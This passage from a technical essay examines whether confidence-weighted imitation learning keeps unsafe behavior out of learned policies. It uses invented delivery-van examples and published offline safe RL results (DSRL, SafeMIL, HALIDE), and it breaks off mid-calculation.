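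Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, also drops the assumption that one policy is correct for everyone. He groups demonstrations by the reward that each seems to pursue and learns a separate policy for each group. This predicted students' decisions in a tutoring system better than the methods he compared it with. Applied to the vans, it could put Anna and Ben in one group and the speeders in another, so neither group's habits would count as noise. Someone would still have to choose which group to copy. On a pendulum task, Tangkaratt and colleagues found that a version of GAIL with several modes of behavior did well or badly depending on which mode they selected. Islam also needed outside information, in the form of a quality ranking, to benefit from mixed-quality data. Without the ranking, adding suboptimal demonstrations made the policy worse.

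The outside evidence has to be about the violation itself, so trusting drivers because they are punctual doesn't help. Even Anna's good record on residential streets isn't evidence of whether she stops fully at stop signs.

The manager can also use labels only to choose among habits that appear in the logs. If all five drivers speed on the street, the manager can mark them all as unreliable there, but reweighting their trips will not produce an example of driving at 30.

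## Whether unsafe behavior receives low confidence

Weighting makes some demonstrations count for less than others, and it is natural to hope that the dangerous ones will be among them. Zhang and colleagues come close to this hope in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, where they write that confidence scores let a policy learn from useful but suboptimal demonstrations while avoiding the negative effects of malicious ones. As an argument for safety, the idea has two premises and a conclusion:

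- P1: Unsafe behavior gets lower confidence than safe behavior.
- P2: A lower weight keeps behavior out of the learned policy.
- Conclusion: The learned policy is safe.

P1 concerns only the scores, while P2 concerns what training does with the weights and could be false even if every score were right. Zhang and colleagues' example of a malicious demonstration is one that fails the task, and failure tends to lower a score. But unsafe behavior can also complete the task, as when a van driver runs red lights and finishes first.

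At a minimum, P1 requires reckless drivers to score lower than careful, capable ones. But clumsy drivers who harm nobody are also safe, and Ray and colleagues rank them above every rule-breaker. P1 therefore holds fully only if reckless drivers score lower than these clumsy drivers too.

### Constraints matter where breaking them pays

Let $J(\kappa)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve within a cost budget $\kappa$. A larger budget allows every policy that a smaller one allows, so $J(\kappa)$ never decreases as $\kappa$ grows. If the best policy overall stays within the budget, the constraint is unnecessary. For example, swerving between lanes on an empty road is dangerous but also wastes time, so training for return alone would tend to remove it.

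In all other cases, the policy with the highest return breaks the constraint, so a score that rises with return is highest for a violator. P1 therefore tends to hold only where the constraint isn't needed. But this reasoning applies only to the top of the ranking. A particular dataset may contain no capable violators, and many unsafe drivers earn low returns because they drive badly.

High performance can be evidence of a violation. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) infers an unknown constraint from safe, near-optimal demonstrations. It searches for trajectories that outperform the demonstrations while satisfying all known constraints. Because the demonstrator did not choose these better trajectories, the method treats them as violating the unknown constraint. If 40 minutes is the fastest lawful time for a delivery route, a van that finishes it in 35 minutes under the same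 conditions must have broken a rule. A confidence score that rises with return would give that trip the highest confidence of any in the logs.

### One hundred drives

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. The logs contain 60 careful drives, 30 reckless ones, and 10 that are slow but safe. Each reckless drive runs three red lights, and the budget allows an average of one per drive. A drive with return $R$ gets the weight $e^{R/4}$.

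| Kind of drive | Number | Return | Red lights run | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 10 | 0 | 12.2 | 41.7% |
| Reckless | 30 | 14 | 3 | 33.1 | 56.7% |
| Slow and safe | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.6% |

Weighting raises the reckless share from 30% to about 57% and lowers the slow, safe share from 10% to under 2%. This improves return, as intended. A policy that reproduced the weighted mixture would have an average return of 12.2, compared with 10.6 for the original mixture. But it would also run 1.7 red lights per drive instead of 0.9, exceeding the budget that the policy would have met without the weights.

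The divisor of 4 determines how strongly the weights favor high returns. The reckless share would be 43% with a divisor of 8 and 79% with a divisor of 2. No divisor brings it below 30%, because any weight that increases with return gives the reckless drives more than the average weight.

### Return and cost in recorded data

The example assumes that reckless drives have the highest returns. Checking this requires data that record both return and cost. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides such a collection, called DSRL, with more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks and a reward and a cost for each step. The trajectories have no confidence scores, but their rewards show which ones a score based on return would favor.

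The tasks come from SafetyGymnasium, BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive. In the first two, simple simulated robots run, circle an area, push objects or travel to a goal. In MetaDrive, a car drives through traffic and incurs a cost when it collides, leaves the road or speeds.

To collect the DSRL data, Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms with gradually rising or falling cost limits. They then merged the trajectories and removed many that had nearly the same return and cost as others. For MetaDrive, they varied how aggressively the recorded car drove. Because of the removal, the number of unsafe trajectories in DSRL doesn't show how common unsafe behavior would be in a real fleet. The relation between return and cost is more informative.

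Liu and colleagues plotted each trajectory's return against its cost. The best return tends to rise with cost in the BulletSafetyGym tasks, SafetyGymnasium's velocity tasks and most of the MetaDrive tasks. MetaDrive is the closest match to the vans, and in most of its tasks the best returns tend to come with more collisions, speeding or time off the road.

The plots show no clear rise for SafetyGymnasium's Goal, Button and Push tasks. These tasks use random starting positions, so a robot with a clear path to its goal can earn a high return without touching a hazard. A van that meets no traffic can likewise finish early without breaking any rule. A fast trip therefore suggests a violation only if conditions were the same for the trips being compared.

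The trade-off reappears even in these tasks when results are averaged over several episodes. Liu and colleagues report that it is clear in the training curves of the policies that produced the data. A score based on a policy's average return, such as the one Wang, Du and Xu used, could therefore favor risk-taking policies even where the trade-off doesn't appear in single trajectories.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) tests a method that learns from unsafe examples, using safe and unsafe trajectories selected from six SafetyGymnasium tasks in DSRL. Both groups had returns above the 50% mark, but the safe trajectories came from the lowest quarter of costs and the unsafe ones from the highest. The last column below, calculated from the paper's averages, gives the unsafe share of a half-and-half mixture after weighting each trajectory in proportion to its return.

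| Task | Mean cost, safe | Mean cost, unsafe | Mean return, safe | Mean return, unsafe | Unsafe share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d Velocity | 12.08 | 324.70 | 2,501.99 | 2,941.42 | 54% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 9.94 | 166.64 | 128.99 | 209.89 | 62% |
| Ant Velocity | 16.46 | 221.30 | 1,864.79 | 2,864.90 | 61% |
| Point Circle | 11.97 | 255.14 | 39.17 | 50.20 | 56% |
| Point Goal | 11.96 | 88.00 | 22.70 | 22.97 | 50% |
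| Point Button | 12.47 | 174.18 | 27.67 | 30.10 | 52% |

The unsafe demonstrations have a higher mean return than the safe ones in all six tasks. Liu and colleagues used cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium. Every safe group's mean cost is below the lowest of these limits, and every unsafe group's is above the highest.

The gap in return is larger when the reward is more closely tied to the violation. In the velocity tasks, the robot is rewarded for moving as fast as possible but must stay under a speed limit, so speeding raises the return. The unsafe group's return is 54% higher for Ant and 63% higher for Swimmer. In the Circle task, the robot gets the most reward by circling close to a boundary it must not cross, and the gap is 28%. In the Goal task, the hazards are just obstacles on the way, and the gap is only 1%, with mean returns of 22.97 and 22.70. Burnwal and colleagues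 don't report the spread around these means, so the Goal result is best treated as a tie. Even a tie contradicts P1, which requires unsafe behavior to score lower.

The pattern may be stronger in this data than elsewhere, for two reasons. Burnwal and colleagues left out trajectories with low returns, so the comparison covers only capable behavior. Most of the policies that generated the data also learned to earn as much return as their cost limit allowed, which favors a link between higher cost and higher return. A delivery fleet will also have drivers who gain nothing from driving dangerously, for instance because they are tired or distracted. The table therefore shows that P1 fails for capable violators, but not how many of a real fleet's violators are capable.

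Liu and colleagues' behavioral cloning results cover all 38 tasks and don't depend on this selection. For each task, they trained one policy on the whole dataset and another on only the trajectories that met the cost limit. The table shows average returns and costs. Returns are scaled so that the lowest recorded return is 0 and the highest is 1, and costs are scaled so that 1 equals the limit.

| Environments | Return, all data | Cost, all data | Return, safe data only | Cost, safe data only |
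|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Removing the unsafe trajectories lowered the return in all three sets of environments, and by more than half in MetaDrive. Part of the drop may come from having less data. But if the unsafe trajectories had mostly been failures, removing them should have raised the return.

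In other datasets, return may carry almost no information about safety. If every trip earns a high return and only the safety cost varies, as in the driving data that Burnwal and colleagues have in mind for OSIL, a score based on return would be high for unsafe trips too.

### When unsafe behavior does score low

P1 is more likely to hold when a violation ends the episode, because a van that crashes halfway earns no reward for the rest of the trip. In Zhang and colleagues' robot arm task, for example, the demonstrations that collided with the obstacle ranked lowest.

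This lowers the weight of drives that caused harm, but not of drives that only risked it. Suppose one red light in a thousand ends in a crash. The 30 reckless drives run 90 red lights between them, so the chance that the logs contain no crash and every reckless drive keeps its high return is $0.999^{90}$, or about 91%. If one did crash, that drive would lose weight, but the other 29 would keep theirs despite the same behavior.

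A reward that penalizes the violation itself avoids this problem if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per red light, a reckless drive's return becomes $14-3\lambda$. It falls below the careful drives' 10 only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1.33, and below the slow drives' 4 only if $\lambda$ exceeds 3.33. At $\lambda=2$, a reckless drive scores 8, which is below the careful drives but still above the slow, safe ones, and the reckless share after weighting falls to 23%.

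*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) says that a penalty may "soften" a constraint and allow violations. In a confidence score, this means a driver can make up for running a red light by saving enough time elsewhere.

P1 can also hold because of whose behavior was logged. Liu and colleagues created versions of their datasets that lack the upper half of returns among high-cost trajectories. The remaining high-cost trajectories have low returns, so a score based on return would tend to rank them low. Learning algorithms tended to incur lower costs when trained on these versions. Similarly, if a fleet had already dismissed its fast, reckless drivers, most of its remaining unsafe drivers would be incompetent.

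An entirely safe reference set also supports P1, because an ideal discriminator then gives a score of 0 to running a red light. But someone has to check that the reference drives are safe. If the manager took the ten drives with the highest returns, all ten would be reckless.

### Optimal within the constraint

A defender of confidence weighting can object that "optimal" may mean the best policy within the budget, rather than the one with the highest return however unsafe it is. Under that definition, correct confidence scores should be low for reckless driving.

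Wu and colleagues' formula, $r=\alpha\,p_{\text{opt}}/p$, supports this objection. It holds for any definition of "optimal", so an engineer can set $p_{\text{opt}}$ to the constrained optimum and the reweighting still recovers it.

But the labels must then encode the constraint. The following table applies the formula to whole drives from the example, assuming that the only available kinds of driving are the three in the logs and mixtures of them.

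| Meaning of "optimal" | Careful | Reckless | Slow and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest return, no budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest return with a budget of 0 red lights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest return with an average budget of 1 red light | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows use the same logs and formula, but the careful and reckless drives swap places in the confidence ranking because the labels differ. The first row's labels come from a grader who ignores red lights when scoring drives, and no later step of the method can correct them.

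In the third row, the budget is an average of one red light per drive, and the policy with the highest return uses all of it. It drives recklessly on a third of its trips and carefully on the rest, for a return of 11.3. The logs contain 30 reckless and 60 careful drives, the same proportion, so apart from the slow drives they match the constrained optimum exactly. Correct scores therefore give reckless and careful drives the same confidence of 1. The resulting policy is safe by the standard definition, but P1 is false. To get scores that mark every red light as bad, the manager has to set the budget to zero.

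The confidence labels in published experiments have mostly come from return or from resemblance to a fully trained policy, neither of which includes a separate constraint. Redefining confidence as optimality within a constraint would still require a safety judgment. A grader would have to notice violations, which is most of the work of building a cost label, and also know how well a driver can do without committing any.

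### Graders with different standards

Human graders can supply that judgment if they look for safety, but they may not all apply the same standard. For example, a drive's score might be the share of yes votes from a panel of ten, where five people approve any drive that arrives on time and the other five approve any drive that breaks no rules. Safe drives that arrive on time score 1, while reckless drives that arrive on time and safe drives that arrive late both score 0.5. If seven of the ten judge by punctuality, the reckless drives score 0.7 and the late ones 0.3.

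Graders who agree on the standard can still differ in caution. Zhang and colleagues warn that a conservative, careful person may give a demonstration lower confidence than an optimistic person would. Suppose the fleet has two depots, each with its own grader. The cautious grader gives careful drives 0.6 and reckless drives 0.2, while the lenient one gives them 0.9 and 0.7. Both graders rank careful drives higher, so P1 holds at each depot. In the pooled data, however, the lenient grader's reckless drives (0.7) score higher than the cautious grader's careful drives (0.6). Putting the scores on a common scale before pooling them, for example by having both people grade some of the same drives, would reduce this problem.

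Graders will also miss some violations, for instance when the traffic light is outside the camera's view. Liu and colleagues simulated this kind of error by relabeling 1%, 5% or 10% of high-cost trajectories as having a low cost and a high return. Several safe reinforcement learning algorithms then did much worse, with lower returns and higher costs. Those algorithms learn from recorded rewards and costs rather than confidence scores, so the size of the effect may be different in confidence-weighted imitation learning. But a grader who mistakes a reckless drive for an excellent one makes the same error, and the drive gets a high weight.

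### One number for two faults

The slow, safe drives score 0 in all three rows of the table of meanings, and the reckless drives also score 0 under a budget of zero. Both kinds fall short of the constrained optimum, one because it is slow and the other because it is dangerous, but anyone who sees only the score can't tell them apart. The same happens with a penalty of 3.33 per red light, which gives both kinds a score of 4.

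A single score can rank every safe drive above every unsafe one only if safety takes priority over everything else. If each drive gets a 1 for running no red lights and a 0 otherwise, the reckless drives drop out of the training data and P1 holds completely. But the score no longer helps the policy learn from the more skilled drivers, because slow drives count as much as careful ones. The average return is 9.1, compared with 10.6 for the original logs.

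The difference between slow and dangerous driving matters most when few drives are both careful and capable. Liu and colleagues built "tempting" datasets by removing the upper half of returns among low-cost trajectories, so the remaining safe trajectories have low returns and high returns come mostly with high costs. In the BulletSafetyGym tasks, algorithms trained on these datasets usually had high returns and high costs.

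The vans' logs would become tempting in this sense if the 60 careful drives were missing. The ten slow drives would then be the only ones of the remaining 40 that show a van stopping at a red light, and the weights $e^{R/4}$ would reduce their share from 25% to under 3%.

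## What a low weight removes from the learned policy

Even if P1 holds, the safety argument still needs P2. There is some reason to doubt P2, because weighted cloning changes only how often an example effectively appears in training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) notes that weighted cloning never changes the data themselves.

### The exact solution

In the simplest case, the policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of logged examples of action $a$ in state $s$. Weighted behavioral cloning then minimizes

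$$-\sum_{s,a}w(s,a)\,n(s,a)\,\log\pi(a|s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi(a|s)=1\ \text{ for every } s.$$

The states share no parameters, so we can solve for each one separately. With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu_s$ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a|s)$ to zero gives $\pi(a|s)=w(s,a)\,n(s,a)/\mu_s$. The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes $\mu_s$ and leaves

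$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{w(s,a)\,n(s,a)}{\sum_b w(s,b)\,n(s,b)}.$$

Suppose the logs contain 100 approaches to the same red light. In 90 of them the driver stops, and these examples have a weight of 0.9. In the other ten the driver goes through, and these have a weight of 0.1. The products are 81 and 1, so the van runs the light with probability 1/82, or 1.2%. Without weights it would be 10%. But if the van meets the light 100 times and decides independently each time, the chance that it runs the light at least once is

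$$1-\left(\tfrac{81}{82}\right)^{100}\approx 71\%.$$

To bring this chance down to 1%, the weight on running the light would have to be about 0.0008.

Many methods don't allow weights that small. DWBC's clipping limits the ratio between the weights of unlabeled steps to nine, the same ratio as in this example. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) keeps the weights of whole trajectories between 0.001 and 2. At those limits, the chance of running the light falls to 0.6% over 100 visits, but it is still 43% over 10,000, which a fleet could reach quickly. Pandian and Baheri describe their method as down-weighting or discarding corrupted data, but its lower limit is above zero, so it never fully discards a trajectory.

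Some engineers use the weights to choose which examples to load instead of multiplying the loss by them. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding challenge, notes that the two methods are equivalent in expectation. Training would load a frame with a weight of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, about once for every seven times it loads a frame with a weight of 1, although *Learning to Fold* says that such a frame is almost never loaded.

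### Where the weight has no effect

If the weight depends only on the state, it cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the solution. For example, if a grader gave every step on an icy road a low score because icy roads are dangerous, the van would still brake gently or speed on ice exactly as often as the drivers in the logs did.

The weight also makes no difference if the logs show only the unsafe action in some state. Suppose only reckless drivers work at night, and all ten who reach a certain empty junction run its red light. With a weight of 0.1, the solution is

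$$\pi(\text{drive on}\mid\text{night junction})=\frac{0.1\times10}{0.1\times10}=1.$$

A low weight only makes an action less likely relative to other actions recorded in the same state. If a state has only one recorded action, the learned policy gives that action a probability of 1, even when its weight is 0.001.

A neural network shares parameters between states, so examples of stopping by day could make the van more likely to stop at night. How much they help depends on how similarly the network represents the two situations. Pandian and Baheri's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the night junction, because it bounds the policy's average loss on clean trajectories, none of which include that junction.

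### Removing the examples completely

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of training data for language models, describes data selection as a hard version of reweighting, in which rejected examples have a weight of 0. At the first red light, selection works as intended, and the table gives running the light a probability of 0. At the night junction, selection removes all the data, so the solution becomes 0/0 and the policy is undefined. A trained network would still output some action there, based on what it learned in other states. That action might be to stop, but the data don't guarantee it. The engineer can at least see that the data are missing and collect more, or have the van hand over control.

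Burnwal and colleagues describe both options for SafeMIL, which estimates a cost for each trajectory. It can keep only the trajectories with an estimated cost below a threshold, or it can give each trajectory the weight

$$w(\tau)=e^{-\hat C(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\hat C(\tau)$ is the estimated total cost. The weighted version uses all the data, and it is the one in their training algorithm. They set $\beta$ to 0.5, so an extra 5 units of estimated cost make the weight about 22,000 times smaller. Such a weight is close to a hard filter wherever the cost estimates are far apart.

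*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) combines weighting and filtering for language models. It learns weights that bring the training data closer to a trusted safe set and further from a harmful one. It then deletes all but the $K$ highest-weighted examples, because small gradients from severely harmful examples might add up. The remaining examples get new weights proportional to $e^{w_i}$. Since the original weights $w_i$ lie between 0 and 1, no remaining example can count more than about 2.7 times as much as another. In a large dataset the new weights would usually be almost equal, so most of the screening probably comes from the deletion.

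### When the policy can practice

Adversarial imitation can avoid some of these problems because it matches the whole occupancy measure. A policy trained by interacting with the environment can learn to stay out of states where the demonstrators behaved badly.

Suppose each trip has two steps. At a fork, 90 of 100 drivers turn onto the main road and 10 turn toward a shortcut through a pedestrian zone. Each driver then follows the chosen route to its end. Driving through the zone has a weight of 0.1, and every other step, including the turn toward the zone, has a weight of 0.9.

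Behavioral cloning does not use the low weight. It gives both choices at the fork the same weight, so the van takes the shortcut on 10% of its trips. Inside the zone, the logs contain only one action, and the van copies it.

Weighted GAIL compares the van's steps with those in the weighted demonstrations. Driving through the zone makes up 0.6% of the demonstration steps, but a van that takes the shortcut on 10% of its trips spends 5% of its steps there. The discriminator therefore gives these steps a low reward, and reinforcement learning makes the turn toward the zone less likely. The van can't match the weighted data exactly, because they contain nine times as much turning toward the zone as driving through it. Without GAIL's term for randomness, the van comes closest by taking the shortcut on 4.8% of trips.

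Practice roughly halves the dangerous driving. If the turn also had a weight of 0.1, both methods would take the shortcut on 1.2% of trips. Any positive weight leaves some of the unsafe behavior in the distribution that GAIL tries to match. A separate cost penalty could lower the van's reward for entering the zone at all.

These calculations also assume a perfectly trained discriminator. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitating from Auxiliary Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Density Weighted Regression* that discriminators are hard to train to their optimum and that the resulting errors can make training unstable. They propose a supervised method that weights each example by comparing how likely its action is under expert and lower-quality behavior. But their final objective replaces the batch average of weight times error with the average weight times the average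 error. This gives every example in a batch the same weight, so the policy learns bad examples as strongly as good ones.

### Weights in large neural networks

In the exact solution, actions recorded in the same state trade off against each other. But two camera images of a junction are almost never identical, so a large network may be able to reproduce the recorded action for every image in the logs. If it does, each example's loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by a weight makes little difference.

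*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) reports this effect in image classifiers. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weight ratios between the classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Networks with different weights made the same prediction on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabeled 5% of the training images.

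*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical explanation, which *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with a simple case. If a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, long training with cross-entropy loss leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and because the copies all lie in the same place, the boundary doesn't change.

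Policies that predict continuous actions, such as a steering angle, often use squared error instead. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for this loss. Very wide networks that fit all the training data end up making nearly the same predictions with or without weights. The theorem requires each example's weight to settle at a value above zero, so it doesn't apply when an engineer deletes the unsafe examples. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class changed the predictions even though reweighting did not.

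If the vans' policy lost the effect of its weights in this way, it might run the red light in about 10% of similar situations instead of 1.2%. It would then almost certainly run the light at least once in 100 visits. This estimate extrapolates from theory and image classification, and driving data may behave differently. For example, if the images leave out something that influenced the drivers, even a large network may not predict every action, and the weights would still matter.

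Stopping early is one way to preserve the effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only ten. Without weights, the network learned to tell the rare digits apart only at step 183. With larger weights on the rare digits, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a feature is

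$$T_i=\frac{1}{\sigma_i\lambda_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the feature's strength in the data and $\lambda_i$ is its effective weight. The model reaches the same end point with or without weights. Applied to the vans, this suggests that a low weight delays learning to run red lights but doesn't prevent it, so an engineer would have to stop training in time.

Ordinary training may often stop early enough for the weights to still affect the model. Byrd and Lipton note that engineers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, while the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Short training may also help explain a positive result in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025). A language model fine-tuned on reweighted math problems with deliberately corrupted solutions performed almost as well as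 one trained on the original data. But this experiment measured general performance, so it doesn't show whether a rare harmful behavior would disappear.

Regularization, which discourages extreme solutions, can also help. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large network parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, another form of regularization, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that the effect faded with training and that L2 regularization partly restored it. With L2 regularization, the effect therefore depends on the penalty's strength as well as the weights. For squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that regularization changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse.

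Wang, Chatterji and colleagues change the loss instead. They attribute the weights' fading effect to cross-entropy, which becomes exponentially small for examples the network classifies confidently. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights still matter even when the network fits every example. In their experiments, this loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

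Weights can also work if only a small part of the network is trained. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study retraining of the last layer, where there are often too few parameters to fit every example. They find that the weights have to be stronger than the class sizes suggest. If $m$ is the smaller class's share of the data and $\delta$ is the number of features per training example, the best weight on the smaller class in their simplified setting is

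$$\frac{1-m}{m}+\left(\frac{1-m}{m}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2m-\delta}.$$

With $m=0.2$ and $\delta=0.2$, the usual weight would be 4, but the best is 7. If $\delta$ is greater than $2m$, no weight can make the two classes' error rates equal. In this setting, weighting gives lower errors than discarding examples from the larger class, especially when data are scarce.

### The loss of effective data

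Uneven weights also reduce the amount of data that the policy learns from. A standard measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same statistical precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$ when all $n$ weights are equal and close to 1 when one example has nearly all the weight. In the red-light example it is $82^2/73$, or about 92 of the 100 examples, so the weighting reduces the effective sample size very little.

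The loss is much larger when safe behavior is rare. The next table assumes ten of 100 examples are safe, each with a weight of 0.9. The first column gives the weight of the other 90.

| Weight of unsafe examples | Unsafe share after weighting | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 36 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 12 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10 |
| 0 | 0% | 10 |

With a weight of 0.1, the policy would still be unsafe half the time, even though the effective sample size falls by almost two thirds. A much lower weight cuts the unsafe share to 1%, but the policy then learns almost entirely from the ten safe examples. With so few examples, compounding errors are more likely, and they could include dangerous mistakes that no driver in the logs made.

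Pandian and Baheri's error bound has a related trade-off. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is corrupted, the maximum weight $C$ has to be at least $1/(1-\alpha)$ to avoid underweighting clean trajectories, but a larger $C$ loosens the bound. With 90% of the data corrupted, $C$ would have to be at least 10, and they used 2. Raising $C$ from 2 to 10 would make the limited-data term, which is proportional to $C$, five times as large. The discriminator-error term grows with $(1+C)^2$ and would be about 13 times as large.

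In experiments, the method kept more than 80% of its original return with up to 60% of the trajectories corrupted by noise, shuffled observations or inverted rewards. The reported results were good even when all the trajectories were corrupted, a case the theory doesn't cover because there are no clean trajectories to favor. These results concern return, so they don't establish how much unsafe behavior remained.

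### Rare failures and average cost

Suppose the van reaches the red light once per trip, and running it carries a penalty of 50. If the van runs the light with probability 1/82, the average penalty is 0.61 per trip. This is within a limit of 1, even though about one trip in 82 incurs a penalty of 50.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures these bad cases more directly. At level $q$, it is the average cost of the worst share $q$ of trips. If $C$ is a trip's cost and $c_q$ is the cost that a share $q$ of trips reaches or exceeds, then

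$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q=\mathbb{E}\left[C\mid C\ge c_q\right].$$

(The formula needs a small adjustment when many trips tie at $c_q$.) For the van, the CVaR at 1% is 50, because every trip in the worst 1% runs the light. At 20% it is about 3, because most trips in the worst fifth have zero cost. The level therefore has to be low enough to capture the kind of failure that matters.

Burnwal and colleagues report CVaR at 20% as well as average cost. The table compares plain behavioral cloning with SafeMIL on their six tasks. Each value is the difference from the average cost of a reference policy that they trained with full reward and cost labels.

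| Task | Cloning, average | Cloning, worst 20% | SafeMIL, average | SafeMIL, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d Velocity | 14.72 | 61.06 | 1.19 | 6.95 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 89.79 | 221.96 | 10.16 | 56.48 |
| Ant Velocity | 38.51 | 128.14 | 0.86 | 5.32 |
| Point Circle | 83.38 | 226.96 | 39.18 | 106.54 |
| Point Goal | 10.33 | 49.02 | 5.61 | 40.72 |
| Point Button | −10.69 | 85.45 | −10.26 | 97.16 |

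On the velocity tasks, SafeMIL greatly reduced both the average cost and the cost of the worst runs. On Point Goal, it nearly halved the average excess cost but reduced the excess cost of the worst runs by only 17%. SafeMIL had to estimate its weights, so these results don't separate the effects of low weights from those of errors in the weights.

On Point Button, SafeMIL's average cost was about 10 below the reference policy's, so it looks safer on that measure. But the worst fifth of its runs averaged about 97 above the reference's average, so the other runs must have averaged about 37 below it. Given the uncertainty in both figures, SafeMIL's worst runs were no better than plain cloning's. The reference policy's worst runs would also have costs above its average, so the 97 overstates the gap between the two policies' worst runs.

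## Weighting whole trajectories, segments or single steps

The red-light examples gave each step its own weight, but many methods give one weight to a whole trip or to a segment such as a single turn. This choice affects both premises of the safety argument, because it determines whether a brief dangerous moment can get a low score and how much good driving loses weight along with it.

### A short violation in a long trip

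Suppose a trip has 1,000 steps. The driver handles 995 of them well, with a confidence of 0.95 each, and spends the other five running a red light, with a confidence of 0.05 each. The trip's average confidence is

$$\frac{995\times0.95+5\times0.05}{1000}=0.9455.$$

Without the violation, the trip's average would be 0.95, so running the light lowers it by less than half a percent. If every step gets the trip's average as its weight, the five bad steps count about 19 times as much as they would if weighted by their own scores. A clumsy but safe driver who scores 0.90 on every step ranks below the driver who ran the light. P1 fails even though each step has a sensible score.

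The average hides a violation more in longer trips. In a trip of 50 steps, the same five steps would lower the average to 0.86. Using the lowest step score instead would expose the violation, but it would also discard 995 useful steps, and one grading error could remove a good trip. Summing costs avoids this dilution because five violations add up to the same total in a trip of any length. SafeMIL, for which Burnwal and colleagues compared step and trajectory weights, uses such a sum.

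Some data come with only one score per trajectory. *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (2026), which Islam co-wrote and included in his dissertation, introduces HALIDE, a method for learning from students' decisions in a tutoring program. For each of ten problems, students chose to solve it alone, solve it with the program, or read a worked solution. HALIDE applies Islam's grouping by goals to segments instead of whole records, so it can represent goals that change during a session.

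The weight, however, stays the same throughout the session. It depends on $z$, the student's standardized improvement between a test before the session and one after it:

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha z}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights differ. With $\alpha=1$, every decision by a student two standard deviations above the mean gets a weight of 0.88, and every decision by a student two below gets 0.12.

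Islam tested HALIDE on 244 students, 94 of whom counted as experts based on their test results. The table shows how often HALIDE correctly predicted students' decisions in a later semester.

| Training data | Equal weights | Weights from test improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| All students | 69.8% | 77.6% |

Even one score per session made the weaker students' records useful, but the differences are uncertain because accuracy varied by 7 or 8 points across the four test splits. Results were mixed for records of patients at risk of septic shock. HALIDE trained on all the records had a higher F1 score, a measure of prediction accuracy, than weighted training on expert records alone on one dataset (0.869 versus 0.846), but a lower score on another (0.627 versus 0.722). These figures measure agreement with recorded decisions, not harm to students or patients. Islam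 acknowledges that a score for the whole trajectory only approximates the quality of each step.

### The mistake often comes before the harm

Scoring single steps avoids dilution, but the score has to mark the right step. Suppose a van follows a car too closely. The car stops suddenly, and the van's driver brakes as hard as possible but still hits it. The logs record a penalty only at the collision, when the driver is correctly braking, and not at the earlier steps, when the van was following too closely.

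Suppose 12 drivers in the logs end up in this position. Ten brake hard and still hit the car, while two swerve into the oncoming lane, which happens to be empty. If the scores depend on whether a collision follows immediately, braking might get a weight of 0.1 and swerving 0.9. By the exact solution for weighted cloning, the policy then swerves with probability

$$\frac{2\times0.9}{2\times0.9+10\times0.1}=64\%,$$

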